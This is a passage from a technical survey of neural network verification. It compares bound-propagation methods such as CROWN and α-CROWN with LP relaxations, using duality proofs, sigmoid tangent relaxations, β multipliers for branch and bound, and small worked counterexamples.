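where φ(z, α) = A(D(α)z + h) + b⁽ᴸ⁾ and D and h contain the slopes and intercepts used by backward propagation. In this order the slopes may depend on z. A verifier has to choose its slopes first and then accept the worst z, which corresponds to the maximum over α of the minimum over z. Reversing the order can lower the value in general. By the minimax theorem it makes no difference here, because Z and the set of slopes are both convex, closed and bounded, and φ is linear in z for fixed α and linear in α for fixed z. Hence

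p* = max over α of min over z in Z of φ(z, α).

For fixed slopes, the inner problem minimizes a linear function of z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. Substituting the linear layer, as in backward propagation, turns it into a linear function of ẑ⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾. This is an LP of the original kind with one hidden layer fewer, so the same argument applies to it. Once every hidden layer has been treated, only the minimization over the input box remains inside:

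p* = max over α⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ of … max over α⁽¹⁾ of min over x in C of (A⁽⁰⁾x + c).

The innermost minimum is g(α), and the successive maxima combine into a single maximum over all the slopes, which proves the equality. Converting the best slopes back into multipliers also gives an optimal dual solution without overlap, which completes Wang and colleagues' argument.

The exchange must be made one layer at a time because g contains products of slopes from different layers and so does not meet the theorem's conditions as a whole. With the later slopes fixed, φ is linear in the slopes of a single layer. Wang and colleagues make a similar exchange for the multipliers β when they derive their bound, but they use only the weak duality inequality, which ensures that the bound is valid but does not guarantee that it is tight.

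The absolute-value network f = 2·max(0, x) − x on the interval from −1 to 3 illustrates the two orders of choice. Replacing max(0, x) with αx gives the lower bound (2α − 1)x. If x is chosen first, the best slope makes this bound |x|, whose minimum is 0. If the slope is chosen first, α = 1/2 makes the bound 0 for every x, so the two values agree. If the slope had to be either 0 or 1, as under CROWN's rule, choosing it first would give a best bound of −1, while choosing x first would still give 0. The minimax theorem doesn't apply to that restricted choice because the set {0, 1} is not convex.

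### What plain CROWN solves exactly

The exchange was necessary only because the triangle has two lower edges. If each neuron instead had one lower line and one upper line, both chosen in advance, the minimizing ẑ for a given z would lie on one of these lines, and substituting it would give a linear function. Backward propagation solves this smaller LP exactly, without any tuning.

*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) proved this for CROWN under three conditions: the LP has exactly one linear bound in each direction, it uses the same lines as CROWN, and both methods are self-consistent. Self-consistency means that a neuron keeps the same pair of lines in every computation, whether the verifier is bounding the output or some other hidden neuron. The paper reports that without self-consistency, CROWN and the LP can give different bounds even if they use the same lines.

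The reason is again the limits on z, which their LP contains as explicit constraints l ≤ z ≤ u. If the verifier computed l and u with the same lines that appear in the LP, the earlier layers already imply these constraints. If it used other lines, l or u may be tighter than the LP's lines imply, and the constraints then exclude points that backward propagation still includes.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that a costly solver is unnecessary for the smaller LP. This does not make plain CROWN as tight as the triangle LP, because the smaller LP allows more points. With a single lower line αz, the permitted region for one neuron is a polygon of area

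½(u − l)(α|l| + (1 − α)u),

compared with |l|u/2 for the triangle. Under Fast-Lin's rule, α = u/(u − l), the area is exactly twice that of the triangle. In the absolute-value network with α = 1, the smaller LP has its minimum at x = −1 and ẑ = −1, a negative output that no ReLU can produce. Its value is −1, while the triangle excludes this point and has the value 0.

Each choice of slopes α defines a smaller LP with value g(α), and the largest of these values is the value of the triangle LP. Even at the best slopes, the feasible regions of the two LPs can differ. For the absolute-value network, α = 1/2 gives a region of area 4 around a triangle of area 1.5, but the two LPs have the same minimum for this particular output.

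*Fastened CROWN* also proves that, under self-consistency, tighter lines never give a looser bound. A lower line is tighter than another if it lies above the other, but still below the activation function, throughout the interval from l to u. Lyu and colleagues observed that the result can fail when different computations use different lines. It also doesn't help choose the slope for an unstable ReLU, because none of the lines αz with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 lies above another on both sides of zero.

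### A separate set of slopes for each bound

The theorem concerns one output at a time, and the slopes that are best for one output can be poor for another. Let ẑ = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 3, and consider three outputs:

| Output | Bound with slope α | Best slope | LP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ẑ − x | (2α − 1) − 2\|2α − 1\| | 1/2 | 0 |
| ẑ + x | −1 − α | 0 | −1 |
| ẑ − x | 3α − 3 | 1 | 0 |

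No slope is optimal for more than one of these outputs. If a verifier shares one set of slopes among them, its bounds are still valid but no longer all equal the LP values. To match the LP when verifying a classifier, it therefore needs separate slopes for each rival class.

The same applies to intermediate bounds, since each bound on a hidden neuron comes from its own minimization. Lyu and colleagues deliberately gave up self-consistency for this reason, letting every neuron choose the lines that tighten its own bounds. The equality for the triangle LP still holds, because all the lines αz come from the same triangle whatever the slope, so the relaxed earlier layers still imply bounds computed with different slopes.

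However, the number of separate slopes grows quickly with network size. Wang and colleagues put it on the order of L²d² for L layers of d neurons. In a network with five hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons each, the intermediate bounds alone would need 200,000 slopes, assuming the first layer's exact bounds need none. Their implementation lets all neurons in a layer share a set, which reduces the order to L²d and the number in this example to 2,000. Sharing may leave some of the bounds l and u looser than the neurons' own LPs would make them. Once these bounds are fixed, the bound on the final output can still reach the value of the LP built from them, as long as the output has its own slopes.

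The equality also holds only at the maximum of g, and a numerical search may stop below that maximum, particularly because g is not jointly concave in the slopes.

### From ReLU to other activation functions

The layer-by-layer proof used only one property of the ReLU, that its lower boundary is a maximum of straight lines. Every convex function has this property, apart from technicalities at the ends of its domain. The result therefore extends to any activation function σ if a suitable convex region replaces the triangle.

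Salman and colleagues define that region by two envelopes on the interval from l to u. The lower envelope is the largest convex function at or below σ, and the upper envelope is the smallest concave function at or above it. They prove that the region between them is the closed convex hull of the graph of σ, so no smaller convex region contains the graph. They also write the lower envelope as the supremum of all lines az + c that lie below σ on the interval.

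For a neuron with a nonnegative coefficient, minimizing over ẑ now gives the lower envelope, which at each z is the highest of these lines. The pairs (a, c) that describe valid lines form a convex set, and az + c is linear in the pair, so we can exchange the minimum and maximum as before. (This set is unbounded, but the minimax theorem needs only one of the sets to be closed and bounded.) For a negative coefficient, the minimization gives the upper envelope, which at each z is the lowest of the lines above σ. If the earlier layers imply the limits on z, optimizing over lines on both sides therefore gives the value of the convex relaxation built from the two envelopes.

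The search only needs to vary the slopes, not the intercepts. Lyu and colleagues show, without assuming self-consistency, that for given slopes, raising the intercept of a line below σ or lowering the intercept of a line above it never loosens the bound. The best line for a given slope is therefore the one that touches the curve. For a ReLU, the useful lower lines all touch the curve at the kink, and there is only one useful upper line, so one slope per neuron was enough.

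The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has an S-shaped graph that is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. *Fastened CROWN* lists the useful lines for it and for the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which has the same shape:

| Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l < u ≤ 0 | any tangent between l and u | the chord joining the endpoints |
| l < 0 < u | a tangent at a point between l and the point whose tangent passes through (u, σ(u)) | a tangent at a point between u and the point whose tangent passes through (l, σ(l)) |
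| 0 ≤ l < u | the chord joining the endpoints | any tangent between l and u |

In the middle row, one of the two sides is also the chord if the interval is lopsided enough. Otherwise each side has a tangent to tune, and the sign of the coefficient determines which tangent affects the bound.

An LP can only approximate a curved envelope, using a finite number of lines. Lyu and colleagues compared tuned tangents with an LP that had up to three lines on each side. On a 12-layer sigmoid network with 20 neurons per layer, tuning increased the average certified radius by 93 percent over CROWN, while the LP increased it by 38 percent and took 17.6 times as long. Tuned tangents can outperform such an LP because tuning can choose any line of the envelope, so this result does not conflict with the equality theorem. Some of the LP figures are doubtful. On one sigmoid network, the LP's radius was 23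 percent smaller than CROWN's, which Lyu and colleagues suggest solver convergence or random sampling may have caused.

### Duality without a linear program

For the sigmoid, the relaxation with exact envelopes is a convex program with curved constraints, so strong duality is no longer automatic. The usual sufficient condition, Slater's condition, requires a feasible point at which the nonlinear inequalities hold strictly. Salman and colleagues point out that neural network relaxations can easily violate it. Their simplest example is a neuron with weight 0 and bias −1, for which the verifier knows only that −1 ≤ z ≤ 1. The neuron's only possible value is z = −1, where the lower and upper envelopes of the ReLU meet, so no ẑ lies strictly between them. Branch and bound can produce similar cases when a constraint on a later neuron forces an earlier one to the edge of its region.

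Their Theorem 4.1, the strong duality result for bounding functions of limited steepness, does not require Slater's condition. The proof loosens every constraint slightly and tracks how much each layer can change. Limited steepness keeps the change at each layer within a constant multiple of the loosening, so the optimal value can fall by at most a constant times the total loosening. Multipliers measure how fast the optimum falls as constraints loosen. Because this rate is bounded, some finite multipliers give a bound equal to the optimum.

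By Theorem 4.2, the Lagrangian dual of the exact problem, with the equation ẑ = σ(z) left in place, has the same value as the dual of the relaxation with optimal envelopes, so skipping the relaxation does not give a better bound. For fixed multipliers, each neuron contributes the minimum of νz − ν̂σ(z) over the interval from l to u. This expression is linear in the point (z, σ(z)), and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Replacing the graph of σ on this interval with its hull therefore leaves the minimum unchanged. Salman and colleagues prove the theorem with the Fenchel–Moreau theorem and note that Dvijotham and colleagues had already shown the ReLU case.

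The theorem assumes that no two outputs of an activation layer share an input. This holds for functions that act on each neuron separately, and for max pooling over non-overlapping groups of neurons, which takes the largest value in each group. Corollary 4.3 combines the two theorems to show that the optimal layerwise relaxation and the dual of the exact problem have the same value. The functions it covers include the ReLU, the step function, the sigmoid, tanh and polynomials.

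These results hold whether or not the earlier layers imply l ≤ z ≤ u, because Salman and colleagues include these limits as explicit constraints when they minimize over z. They show that, with these constraints, putting weight on both the upper and lower functions of a neuron never improves the bound.

### A sigmoid relaxation with a tunable slope

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, turn the family of tangents into a method that they call α-sig. Its variable is the slope α, as for a ReLU, and a formula supplies the intercept. The sigmoid's derivative at a point t is 1/(2 + 2 cosh t). Setting it equal to α gives

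cosh t = 1/(2α) − 1,

which has one negative and one positive solution when α is below 1/4. The negative t gives the lower tangent and the positive t the upper one, and in both cases the intercept is σ(t) − αt. For α = 0.2, the points of contact are about −0.96 and 0.96, and the lines are 0.2z + 0.469 and 0.2z + 0.531. Both are valid for z between −2 and 2.

The method first computes the smallest and largest permitted slope for each neuron from its l and u. At every step, it runs backward through the network to find the signs of the coefficients, which determine whether it uses the lower or upper tangent. It then updates the slopes by gradient ascent and clips any that leave their permitted range. Lyu and colleagues had already tuned the same tangents by varying the point of contact, so only the explicit formula in terms of the slope is new. Chevalier and colleagues remark that slopes and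 intercepts are "not dual variables in the traditional sense". This agrees with the ReLU case, where a slope is a ratio of multipliers.

They tested α-sig against α-CROWN on random networks with four sigmoid layers, with 300 steps for each method. In the experiment that varied the spread of the weights, α-sig gave slightly better bounds on all ten networks with 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, by 0.03 to 1.06 percent. On networks with 5 or 10 neurons per layer it was usually worse, in one case by 32 percent. Its average running time was 8 to 360 times shorter.

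Chevalier and colleagues attribute the losses to the intermediate bounds. They deliberately gave α-sig loose bounds from interval arithmetic, while α-CROWN computed its own, tighter ones. A tangent is optimal only for the bounds l and u used to compute it, and on the small networks α-CROWN's tighter bounds mattered more than α-sig's better tangents.

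## When slopes alone fall short of the linear program

If a verifier uses limits l and u that are tighter than the relaxed earlier layers imply, the LP can give a strictly better bound than any choice of slopes, even though both use the same limits. This can happen when an exact solver computes the intermediate bounds or when branch and bound splits a neuron.

### The limits contained in the triangle

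The triangle keeps an unstable neuron's z between l and u without a separate constraint. The upper edge and the lower edge ẑ ≥ z give z ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which simplifies to z ≤ u. The upper edge and ẑ ≥ 0 give z ≥ l.

Backward propagation uses l and u only to place the upper line. Once it has replaced ẑ with a line, z can take any value that the relaxed earlier layers allow. Some may lie above u, where the upper line falls below the ReLU. The result is still a valid bound on f, because z stays between l and u for every actual input. But the minimum may occur at a value of z that the LP excludes.

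Mixed integer programming can produce such tight bounds. It requires some variables to be whole numbers, so it can represent each ReLU exactly, with a variable equal to 0 or 1 for its state. Wang and colleagues used it for some of the intermediate bounds of four small, fully connected MNIST networks. They spent 80 percent of the time budget on these bounds before branching began and found that the tighter bounds helped, but they considered the approach impractical for larger networks. Their proofs for the four networks are valid, although the equality theorem doesn't guarantee that slopes reach the LP value there.

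### A network with a duplicated neuron

A small network shows how large the gap can be. Let x range from −1 to 1 and y from −0.1 to 0.1, and take

v = max(0, x) − max(0, x) + y,  f = −max(0, v).

The first hidden layer computes max(0, x) twice, in separate neurons with outputs ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. A third neuron, which is always active, carries y forward. The two copies cancel, so v = y. The exact bounds on v are −0.1 and 0.1, and the true minimum of f is −0.1.

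The relaxation has a separate triangle for each copy, so at x = 0, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ can vary independently between 0 and 1/2. Their difference can be anywhere from −1/2 to 1/2, although in the real network it is always 0. The relaxed first layer therefore allows v to range from −0.6 to 0.6.

Suppose the verifier uses the exact limits on v. The output has a negative coefficient on max(0, v), so backward propagation takes the upper line (v + 0.1)/2:

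f ≥ −(v + 0.1)/2 = −ẑ₁/2 + ẑ₂/2 − y/2 − 0.05.

Now ẑ₁ needs its upper line, (x + 1)/2, and ẑ₂ its lower line, αx. Substituting both gives

f ≥ (α/2 − 1/4)x − y/2 − 0.3,

whose minimum over the input box is −0.35 − |α/2 − 1/4|. The best slope is 1/2 and the best bound is −0.35. No other slope affects the result.

The LP bound is −0.1. The LP's triangle for v requires v ≤ 0.1, and the upper edge then keeps the post-activation at or below 0.1. The slope-based bound instead reaches its minimum at v = 0.6, where the upper line equals 0.35. This point lies outside the triangle because 0.35 is below the ReLU's output of 0.6.

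Looser limits on v make both bounds worse but remove the gap:

| Source of the limits on v | Limits | Best slopes | LP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | ±1.1 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Relaxed first layer | ±0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Exact solver | ±0.1 | −0.35 | −0.1 |

For limits ±w with w between 0.1 and 0.6, the LP value is −w and the best slope-based bound is −(0.6 + w)/2, so tightening the limits raises the slope-based bound only half as much as the LP value. With the exact limits, the LP proves that f + 0.2 is positive, but no choice of slopes does.

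Tighter limits do not always cause a gap. If the output is max(0, v) instead of −max(0, v), slope 0 gives the bound 0, which is also the LP value. A gap appears only if removing the limits on z would change the LP's optimal value.

### The corner case in the dual

The usual derivation of the dual rules out this case in one step. Wong and Kolter argue that the upper and lower constraints of a ReLU cannot both hold with equality, because its input would then exceed one of its bounds, so either λ or μ + γ must be zero at the optimum. But both constraints do hold with equality at the corners (l, 0) and (u, u), where the input equals its bound without exceeding it. At (l, 0), λ and μ may both be positive, and at (u, u), λ and γ may both be positive.

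In the duplicated network, the LP's solution has v = 0.1 and post-activation 0.1, which is the upper corner. With ν̂ = 1 at this neuron, the two sets of multipliers compare as follows:

| | λ | γ | μ | ν | Contribution of v | Rest of the network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward propagation, best slopes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −0.05 | −0.3 | −0.35 |
| Optimal dual solution | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

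Both rows satisfy the cancellation conditions of the dual. The second row loses 0.05 more at v but passes nothing back to the first layer, which avoids a loss of 0.3 there. Slopes alone cannot produce the second row because the backward pass never puts weight on the upper edge and a lower edge at the same time.

The trade-off is clearer if the triangle stays whole instead of being split into three constraints. For given ν and ν̂, an unstable neuron then contributes the minimum of νz − ν̂ẑ over its triangle. A linear function takes its minimum at a corner, so the contribution is

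−max(0, −lν, u(ν̂ − ν)),

with one entry for each corner. If ν is free to take any value, maximizing the resulting bound gives the LP value wherever l and u come from. Backward propagation allows only the values of ν that make the neuron's own cost as small as possible. For positive ν̂ there is one such value, uν̂/(u − l), at which the second and third entries are equal. For negative ν̂ the cost is zero exactly when ν = αν̂ with α between 0 and 1. A different ν costs more at this neuron but may save more in earlier layers. Wong and Kolter set up a similar calculation in an appendix, but they follow the upper edge only from z = 0 to z = u and so leave out the corner (l, 0).

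In their main theorem, Wong and Kolter present the backward recursion as the dual of the LP. Wang and colleagues state in a corollary that optimal slopes reach the LP value whenever l and u are fixed, and Xu and colleagues claim the same for identical intermediate bounds. The duplicated network is a counterexample to all three statements as written, since each would imply that slopes can achieve a bound of −0.1. The statements become correct if l and u are required to be no tighter than the bounds implied by the relaxed earlier layers. Wong and Kolter's algorithm meets this requirement because it computes l and u with the same dual bound. Their guarantees would hold anyway, since they need only a valid lower bound.

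The closest published statements of the condition are for related results. Salman and colleagues explicitly include the limits on z in their relaxation, and Lyu and colleagues require self-consistency when they compare plain CROWN with its smaller LP.

### Giving the limits their own multipliers

The gap closes if the limits on z have multipliers of their own. In the duplicated network, v − 0.1 is never positive on a real input, so adding half of it to the output cannot overestimate f:

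f ≥ −(v + 0.1)/2 + ½(v − 0.1) = −0.1.

The term in v cancels before the backward pass reaches the two copies of max(0, x), and the bound equals the LP value.

Geometrically, the multiplier replaces the upper line (v + 0.1)/2 with the horizontal line at height 0.1. In general, a multiplier on z ≤ u rotates the upper line about the corner (u, u) and makes it flatter. A multiplier on z ≥ l rotates it about (l, 0) and makes it steeper. The new line stays above the ReLU everywhere between l and u, but is looser there than the triangle's edge. For a neuron on its lower line, the same multipliers allow slopes below 0 or above 1, with an intercept that keeps the line valid between l and u.

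With these multipliers, the equality holds for any valid l and u. The layer-by-layer proof minimizes over the vectors z that the earlier layers allow and that also lie within the limits. For fixed slopes this is an LP, so by strong duality, replacing the limits with multipliers doesn't change the value. The remaining minimization is over the earlier layers alone, as before. Each bound then requires up to two more variables per unstable neuron, and unlike the slopes, these variables have no upper limit.

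### What a split adds to the problem

When branch and bound splits an unstable neuron, it adds a limit of the same kind, with one subproblem assuming z ≥ 0 and the other z < 0. Xu and colleagues set l or u to zero, which makes the neuron stable and removes its relaxation error. They note that bound propagation and the LP are then no longer equivalent, even with fixed l and u and optimal slopes. The LP includes the assumption about z as a constraint, while the backward pass only replaces ẑ with z or 0 and still minimizes over the whole input box.

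In the earlier example, f = max(0, x) + x for x between −1 and 3, the best slope before any split is 0, which gives the exact bound of −1. In the subproblem with x ≥ 0, the true minimum is 0. Bound propagation now uses ẑ = x, so f = 2x, and minimizing over the whole interval gives −2, which is worse than the bound before the split. The earlier bound of −1 still applies to the subproblem, but the split has not improved it.

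In this example a verifier could simply shrink the input interval. That doesn't work in general, because a split usually cuts the input box at an angle. Wang and colleagues consider two inputs x and y between −1 and 1 and a split with x − y ≥ 0, which removes half of the square. The smallest box around the remaining triangle is the original square. (They use the split to illustrate a loose bound on x + y, but that quantity has the range −2 to 2 with or without the split. A better illustration is x − 2y, whose minimum rises from −3 to −1.)

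The missing constraints can prevent branch and bound from ever finishing a proof. Xu and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows that the procedure is incomplete if it uses only bound propagation: it may fail to prove a true property even after it has split every ReLU. Their counterexample also contains a duplicated neuron. The output is f = max(0, x) − max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property is f ≥ 0. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems:

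| First neuron | Second neuron | Output used | Computed minimum | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 | x − x | 0 | yes |
| x < 0 | x < 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| x < 0 | x ≥ 0 | −x | −1 | no |
| x ≥ 0 | x < 0 | x | −1 | no |

The last two subproblems contain no inputs, but bound propagation cannot detect this and returns −1 for each. Nothing is left to split, so the proof fails.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the procedure becomes complete if an LP solver identifies the impossible subproblems among those with no neuron left to split. In such a subproblem, every hidden value is a linear function of the input, so checking whether the splits are compatible is an LP. To save time, Xu and colleagues call the solver only when the number of unresolved subproblems reaches a threshold (12,000 in their experiments). If the solver proves a subproblem or finds it impossible, they check its parent next,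 because resolving the parent removes the whole branch.

Missing split constraints matter less when a verifier is only choosing which neuron to split, because the estimates used for that choice are not part of the proof. Fukuda and colleagues describe a common ranking rule, BaBSR, which estimates the effect of a split by setting ν to ν̂ or to 0 and removing the neuron's relaxation term. The estimate has no multiplier for the new constraint.

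### The multiplier β

The multiplier β ≥ 0 that Wang and colleagues attach to each split constraint makes the solver unnecessary. For a split with z ≥ 0 they add −βz to the lower bound on f, and for a split with z < 0 they add βz. Both terms are at most zero throughout the subproblem, so the bound remains valid. The backward recursion becomes

A⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = (A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾)W⁽ⁱ⁾,

where S⁽ⁱ⁾ is a diagonal matrix with −1 for a neuron split to z ≥ 0, +1 for one split to z < 0, and 0 for the others. Setting every β to zero gives the ordinary backward pass, so an existing implementation needs only one extra term per layer. In the dual notation, ν becomes ν̂ + β after a positive split and −β after a negative one.

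The examples show the effect:

- For f = max(0, x) + x with x ≥ 0, the bound is the minimum of (2 − β)x. With β = 2 it rises from −2 to the true value 0.
- For x − 2y with x − y ≥ 0, any β between 1 and 2 gives the exact minimum, −1.
- In the third subproblem of Xu and colleagues' counterexample, β = 1 on the first neuron turns −x into 0, so the property f ≥ 0 follows. In the fourth, β = 1 on the first neuron turns x into 0.

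The last example is a borderline case because an LP cannot express a strict inequality. It replaces x < 0 with x ≤ 0, which leaves the point x = 0. If two splits contradict each other even with non-strict inequalities, β can raise the bound without limit. For example, if one split requires x ≤ 0 and another requires x − ½ ≥ 0, giving both constraints the multiplier β adds βx − β(x − ½) = β/2 to the bound. This matches the general rule that an infeasible LP has an unbounded dual if the dual is feasible.

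A verifier can recognize an impossible subproblem when its lower bound exceeds a known upper bound on the minimum. In practice, it discards any subproblem whose lower bound is positive, including these. Gradient ascent may stop before the bound has risen far enough, which creates unnecessary work but leaves the proof valid. Once every unstable neuron has been split, no slopes remain and the bound is concave in β, so gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that their procedure is complete without an LP solver. They add that most real runs finish or time out long before that stage.

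On three CIFAR-10 networks, with both verifiers using the BaBSR branching rule, Wang and colleagues' verifier timed out on 6, 3 and 0 percent of the properties, against 17, 9 and 1 percent for Xu and colleagues' verifier. The average number of branches fell from about 2,455 to 205 on the deepest network but rose on the other two, so the results don't show that β always reduces branching. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of β, because Wang and colleagues optimized the intermediate bounds with more separate slopes and took the older verifier's figures from Xu and colleagues.

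β restores the equality for the constraints that splits introduce, but it does nothing for tight limits on neurons that remain unsplit. The duplicated network has no splits, so its bound stays at −0.35. Splitting v does not help. In the subproblem with v ≥ 0, the LP of Wang and colleagues contains v ≥ 0 but no longer contains v ≤ 0.1, because it removes the triangle of a split neuron. The relaxed first layer then allows v to reach 0.6, and the LP and the slopes agree on −0.6. The two methods are equivalent again, but only because the LP has lost a useful constraint.

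The same device works for any linear constraint. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the recursion to cutting planes, which are constraints that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. A cutting plane may involve pre-activations, post-activations and ReLU states from several layers at once. Each cutting plane has a multiplier β that changes the coefficients wherever one of its variables appears. The limit v ≤ 0.1 is a simple cutting plane, and β = 1/2 gives the bound −0.1. The paper's theorem guarantees a lower bound on the LP with cutting planes but does not state that the best multipliers attain that LP's value. Constraints that link several neurons can also give a tighter bound than relaxing each neuron separately allows.

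## How re-optimizing intermediate bounds beats the linear program

The comparisons so far used the same fixed l and u for the slopes and the LP. With these bounds fixed, the best slopes can match the LP value but not exceed it. α-CROWN can exceed it because l and u also come from backward bound propagation and depend on slopes of their own. Let α stand for the slopes in the pass that bounds f, and α′ for the slopes in the passes that bound the hidden neurons. α-CROWN optimizes both sets jointly.

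Tighter limits lower the triangle's upper edge, so the new triangle lies inside the old one. The LP then minimizes over fewer points, so its minimum rises or stays the same. Tuning α′ produces this tighter LP, whereas tuning α only searches for the best bound within a fixed LP.

### An example with two hidden layers

Let x range from −1 to 3, and take

T = 2·max(0, x) − x,  f = T − max(0, T − 1).

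As in the earlier worked example, T = |x|. The function f equals |x| up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. Its true minimum is 0, at x = 0.

As in that example, always-active neurons carry forward the values that the formulas use outside a ReLU:

- The first hidden layer has z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 1, so T = 2ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ + 1.
- The second hidden layer has z₃ = T − 1 and z₄ = T + 3, so f = ẑ₄ − ẑ₃ − 3.

Interval arithmetic is enough to show that z₂ and z₄ are never negative, so x and T pass forward with no relaxation error. Only the neurons with inputs x and T − 1 are unstable.

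The limits −1 and 3 on x are exact, but the verifier has to compute the limits on T − 1. For the lower limit, it replaces ẑ₁ with its lower line α′x, because the coefficient of ẑ₁ is 2, which is positive. This gives T − 1 ≥ (2α′ − 1)x − 1. CROWN's rule sets α′ = 1 because 3 > |−1|, so the lower limit is −2. For the upper limit, the verifier replaces ẑ₁ with its upper line ¾(x + 1), which gives T − 1 ≤ x/2 + ½ and an upper limit of 2, regardless of the slopes chosen.

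The output has coefficient −1 on max(0, T − 1), so the backward pass uses the upper line. With limits −2 and 2, this line is (T + 1)/2, and f ≥ T/2 − ½. Replacing T with its lower bound (2α − 1)x gives

f ≥ (α − ½)x − ½.

CROWN's slope α = 1 gives the bound −1. The best slope, α = ½, gives −½, which is also the LP value. The LP attains it at x = 0 and T = 0, where the upper edge of the second unstable neuron's relaxation is at height ½.

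With α′ = ½, the lower bound on T becomes 0 and the limits on T − 1 become −1 and 2. The upper line is now 2T/3, and f ≥ T/3. The four combinations are:

| α′ | α | Limits on T − 1 | Linear lower bound on f | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 and 2 | x/2 − ½ | −1 |
| 1 | ½ | −2 and 2 | −½ | −½ |
| ½ | 1 | −1 and 2 | x/3 | −⅓ |
| ½ | ½ | −1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last row reaches the true minimum. The bound in the third row already exceeds the original LP value of −½, although its output slope still comes from CROWN's rule. Solving the LP again with limits −1 and 2 also gives 0.

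The first LP already implied the better lower bound. Its first-layer constraints include ẑ₁ ≥ 0 and ẑ₁ ≥ x, which add up to T ≥ 0, so T − 1 ≥ −1 at every feasible point. But its upper edge for the second neuron still starts at −2, the lower bound from the earlier calculation. At T − 1 = −1 the edge is therefore at height ½ instead of 0, which accounts for the whole error.

### The gradient path through l and u

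Gradient ascent on the output bound finds the better α′ without a separate objective for tightening the intermediate bounds l and u. The output bound depends on the upper lines, which depend on l and u, which in turn depend on α′. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along this path to give the gradient of the output bound with respect to α′.

Consider an unstable neuron with a negative coefficient A in the output's backward pass, and let z be the value of its pre-activation at the minimizing input, computed with the lines that the pass has chosen for the earlier layers. Differentiating the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) gives

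∂g/∂l = |A|·u(u − z)/(u − l)²,  ∂g/∂u = −|A|·|l|(z − l)/(u − l)².

When z lies between l and u, raising l or lowering u improves the bound. A backward pass computes each limit, so the limit's derivative with respect to α′ has the same form as the derivative of g with respect to α. The chain of dependence is longer in a deep network, because the limits on a late layer also depend on upper lines in earlier layers, which have their own limits and slopes.

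In the example, for α′ between ½ and 1, the lower limit on T − 1 is l = −2α′. At CROWN's starting point, α = α′ = 1, the output's pass reaches its minimum at x = −1, where its lower line puts T at −1 and z at −2. The derivatives are

- ∂g/∂l = 2·4/4² = ½;
- ∂l/∂α′ = −2;
- ∂g/∂α′ = ½·(−2) = −1.

The derivative with respect to α is also −1. A gradient step of size ½ therefore moves both slopes from 1 to ½ and raises the bound from −1 to 0. If the verifier held the limits fixed, the same step would change only α and raise the bound only to −½.

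The formulas apply only to neurons that use their upper line. A neuron on its lower line contributes αz, which doesn't contain l or u, so these limits receive no gradient directly from the output. They affect the output only when one of them crosses zero, which makes the neuron stable and replaces αz with z or 0. The gradient doesn't reflect this change before it happens.

Xu and colleagues described this indirect effect in *Fast and Complete*. Each gradient step can tighten the intermediate bounds, which tightens the relaxation for the next step. An automatic differentiation library computes the derivatives if the program recalculates the intermediate bounds inside the computation it differentiates. LeCates and Wu describe the same effect in their verifier, Luna, whose objective contains only the output bound. They considered adding a term that directly rewards tight intermediate bounds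 but decided against it, because the slope that gives a neuron its tightest bounds may not be the one that tightens the output bound most. Balancing the two aims would also require extra settings that are hard to choose for every network.

### Why an LP solver cannot do this

In an LP, l and u are constants in the constraints. If they were variables, the upper-edge constraint, (u − l)ẑ − uz + ul ≤ 0, would contain the products uẑ, lẑ, uz and ul, so it would no longer be linear. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason an LP solver cannot optimize l and u together with the output.

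If l and u were variables in the linear program, the solver would also move them in the wrong direction. It minimizes f over all its variables, so it would set l and u to the loosest values allowed. The verifier needs the tightest limits it can prove, and then the smallest f under those limits.

In the dual problem both searches are maximizations, but the products remain. The dual objective contains the term ulλ for each upper edge. When the limits l and u are fixed, this term is a constant times the multiplier λ. In joint optimization, l and u depend on the multipliers of the problems that bound the hidden neurons, so the term becomes a product of several unknowns.

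The example shows the consequence. With α = ½ and α′ between ½ and 1, the bound is

g = 3/(1 + α′) − 2.

The bound is a convex function of α′, but an easy maximization needs a concave one. At α′ = ¾ the bound is about −0.29, below the average of its values at ½ and 1, which is −0.25. When l and u are fixed, rewriting the slopes as multipliers makes the dual objective concave. That doesn't help here because the multiplier on ẑ₁ ≥ x in the inner problem is 2α′, so the bound is still convex in the multiplier.

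Gradient ascent may miss the best bound because the bound is not concave in the slopes. Wang and colleagues point out that the proof is still sound, since any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound.

The restriction comes from fixing l and u, not from the algorithm that solves the LP. Bunel and colleagues solve the same LP on graphics processors by splitting it into layers and using a Lagrangian to make neighbouring layers agree. According to Wang and colleagues, this method is as powerful as an LP solver once it converges, but it typically needs hundreds of iterations and cannot easily optimize the intermediate bounds at the same time.

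### How many slopes there are

If every limit on a hidden neuron has its own slopes, then in the notation of Wang and colleagues a neuron in layer i has

2(s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵢ₋₁)

slopes α′, where sₖ is the number of unstable neurons in layer k. The factor 2 is there because l and u come from separate passes. In the earlier network with five hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons, a neuron in the fifth layer has 2 × 400 = 800 slopes, and all the layers together have the 200,000 already mentioned.

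Verifiers differ in how many of these slopes they keep separate:

| Version | Which passes share slopes | Order for L layers of d neurons | Slopes in the five-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
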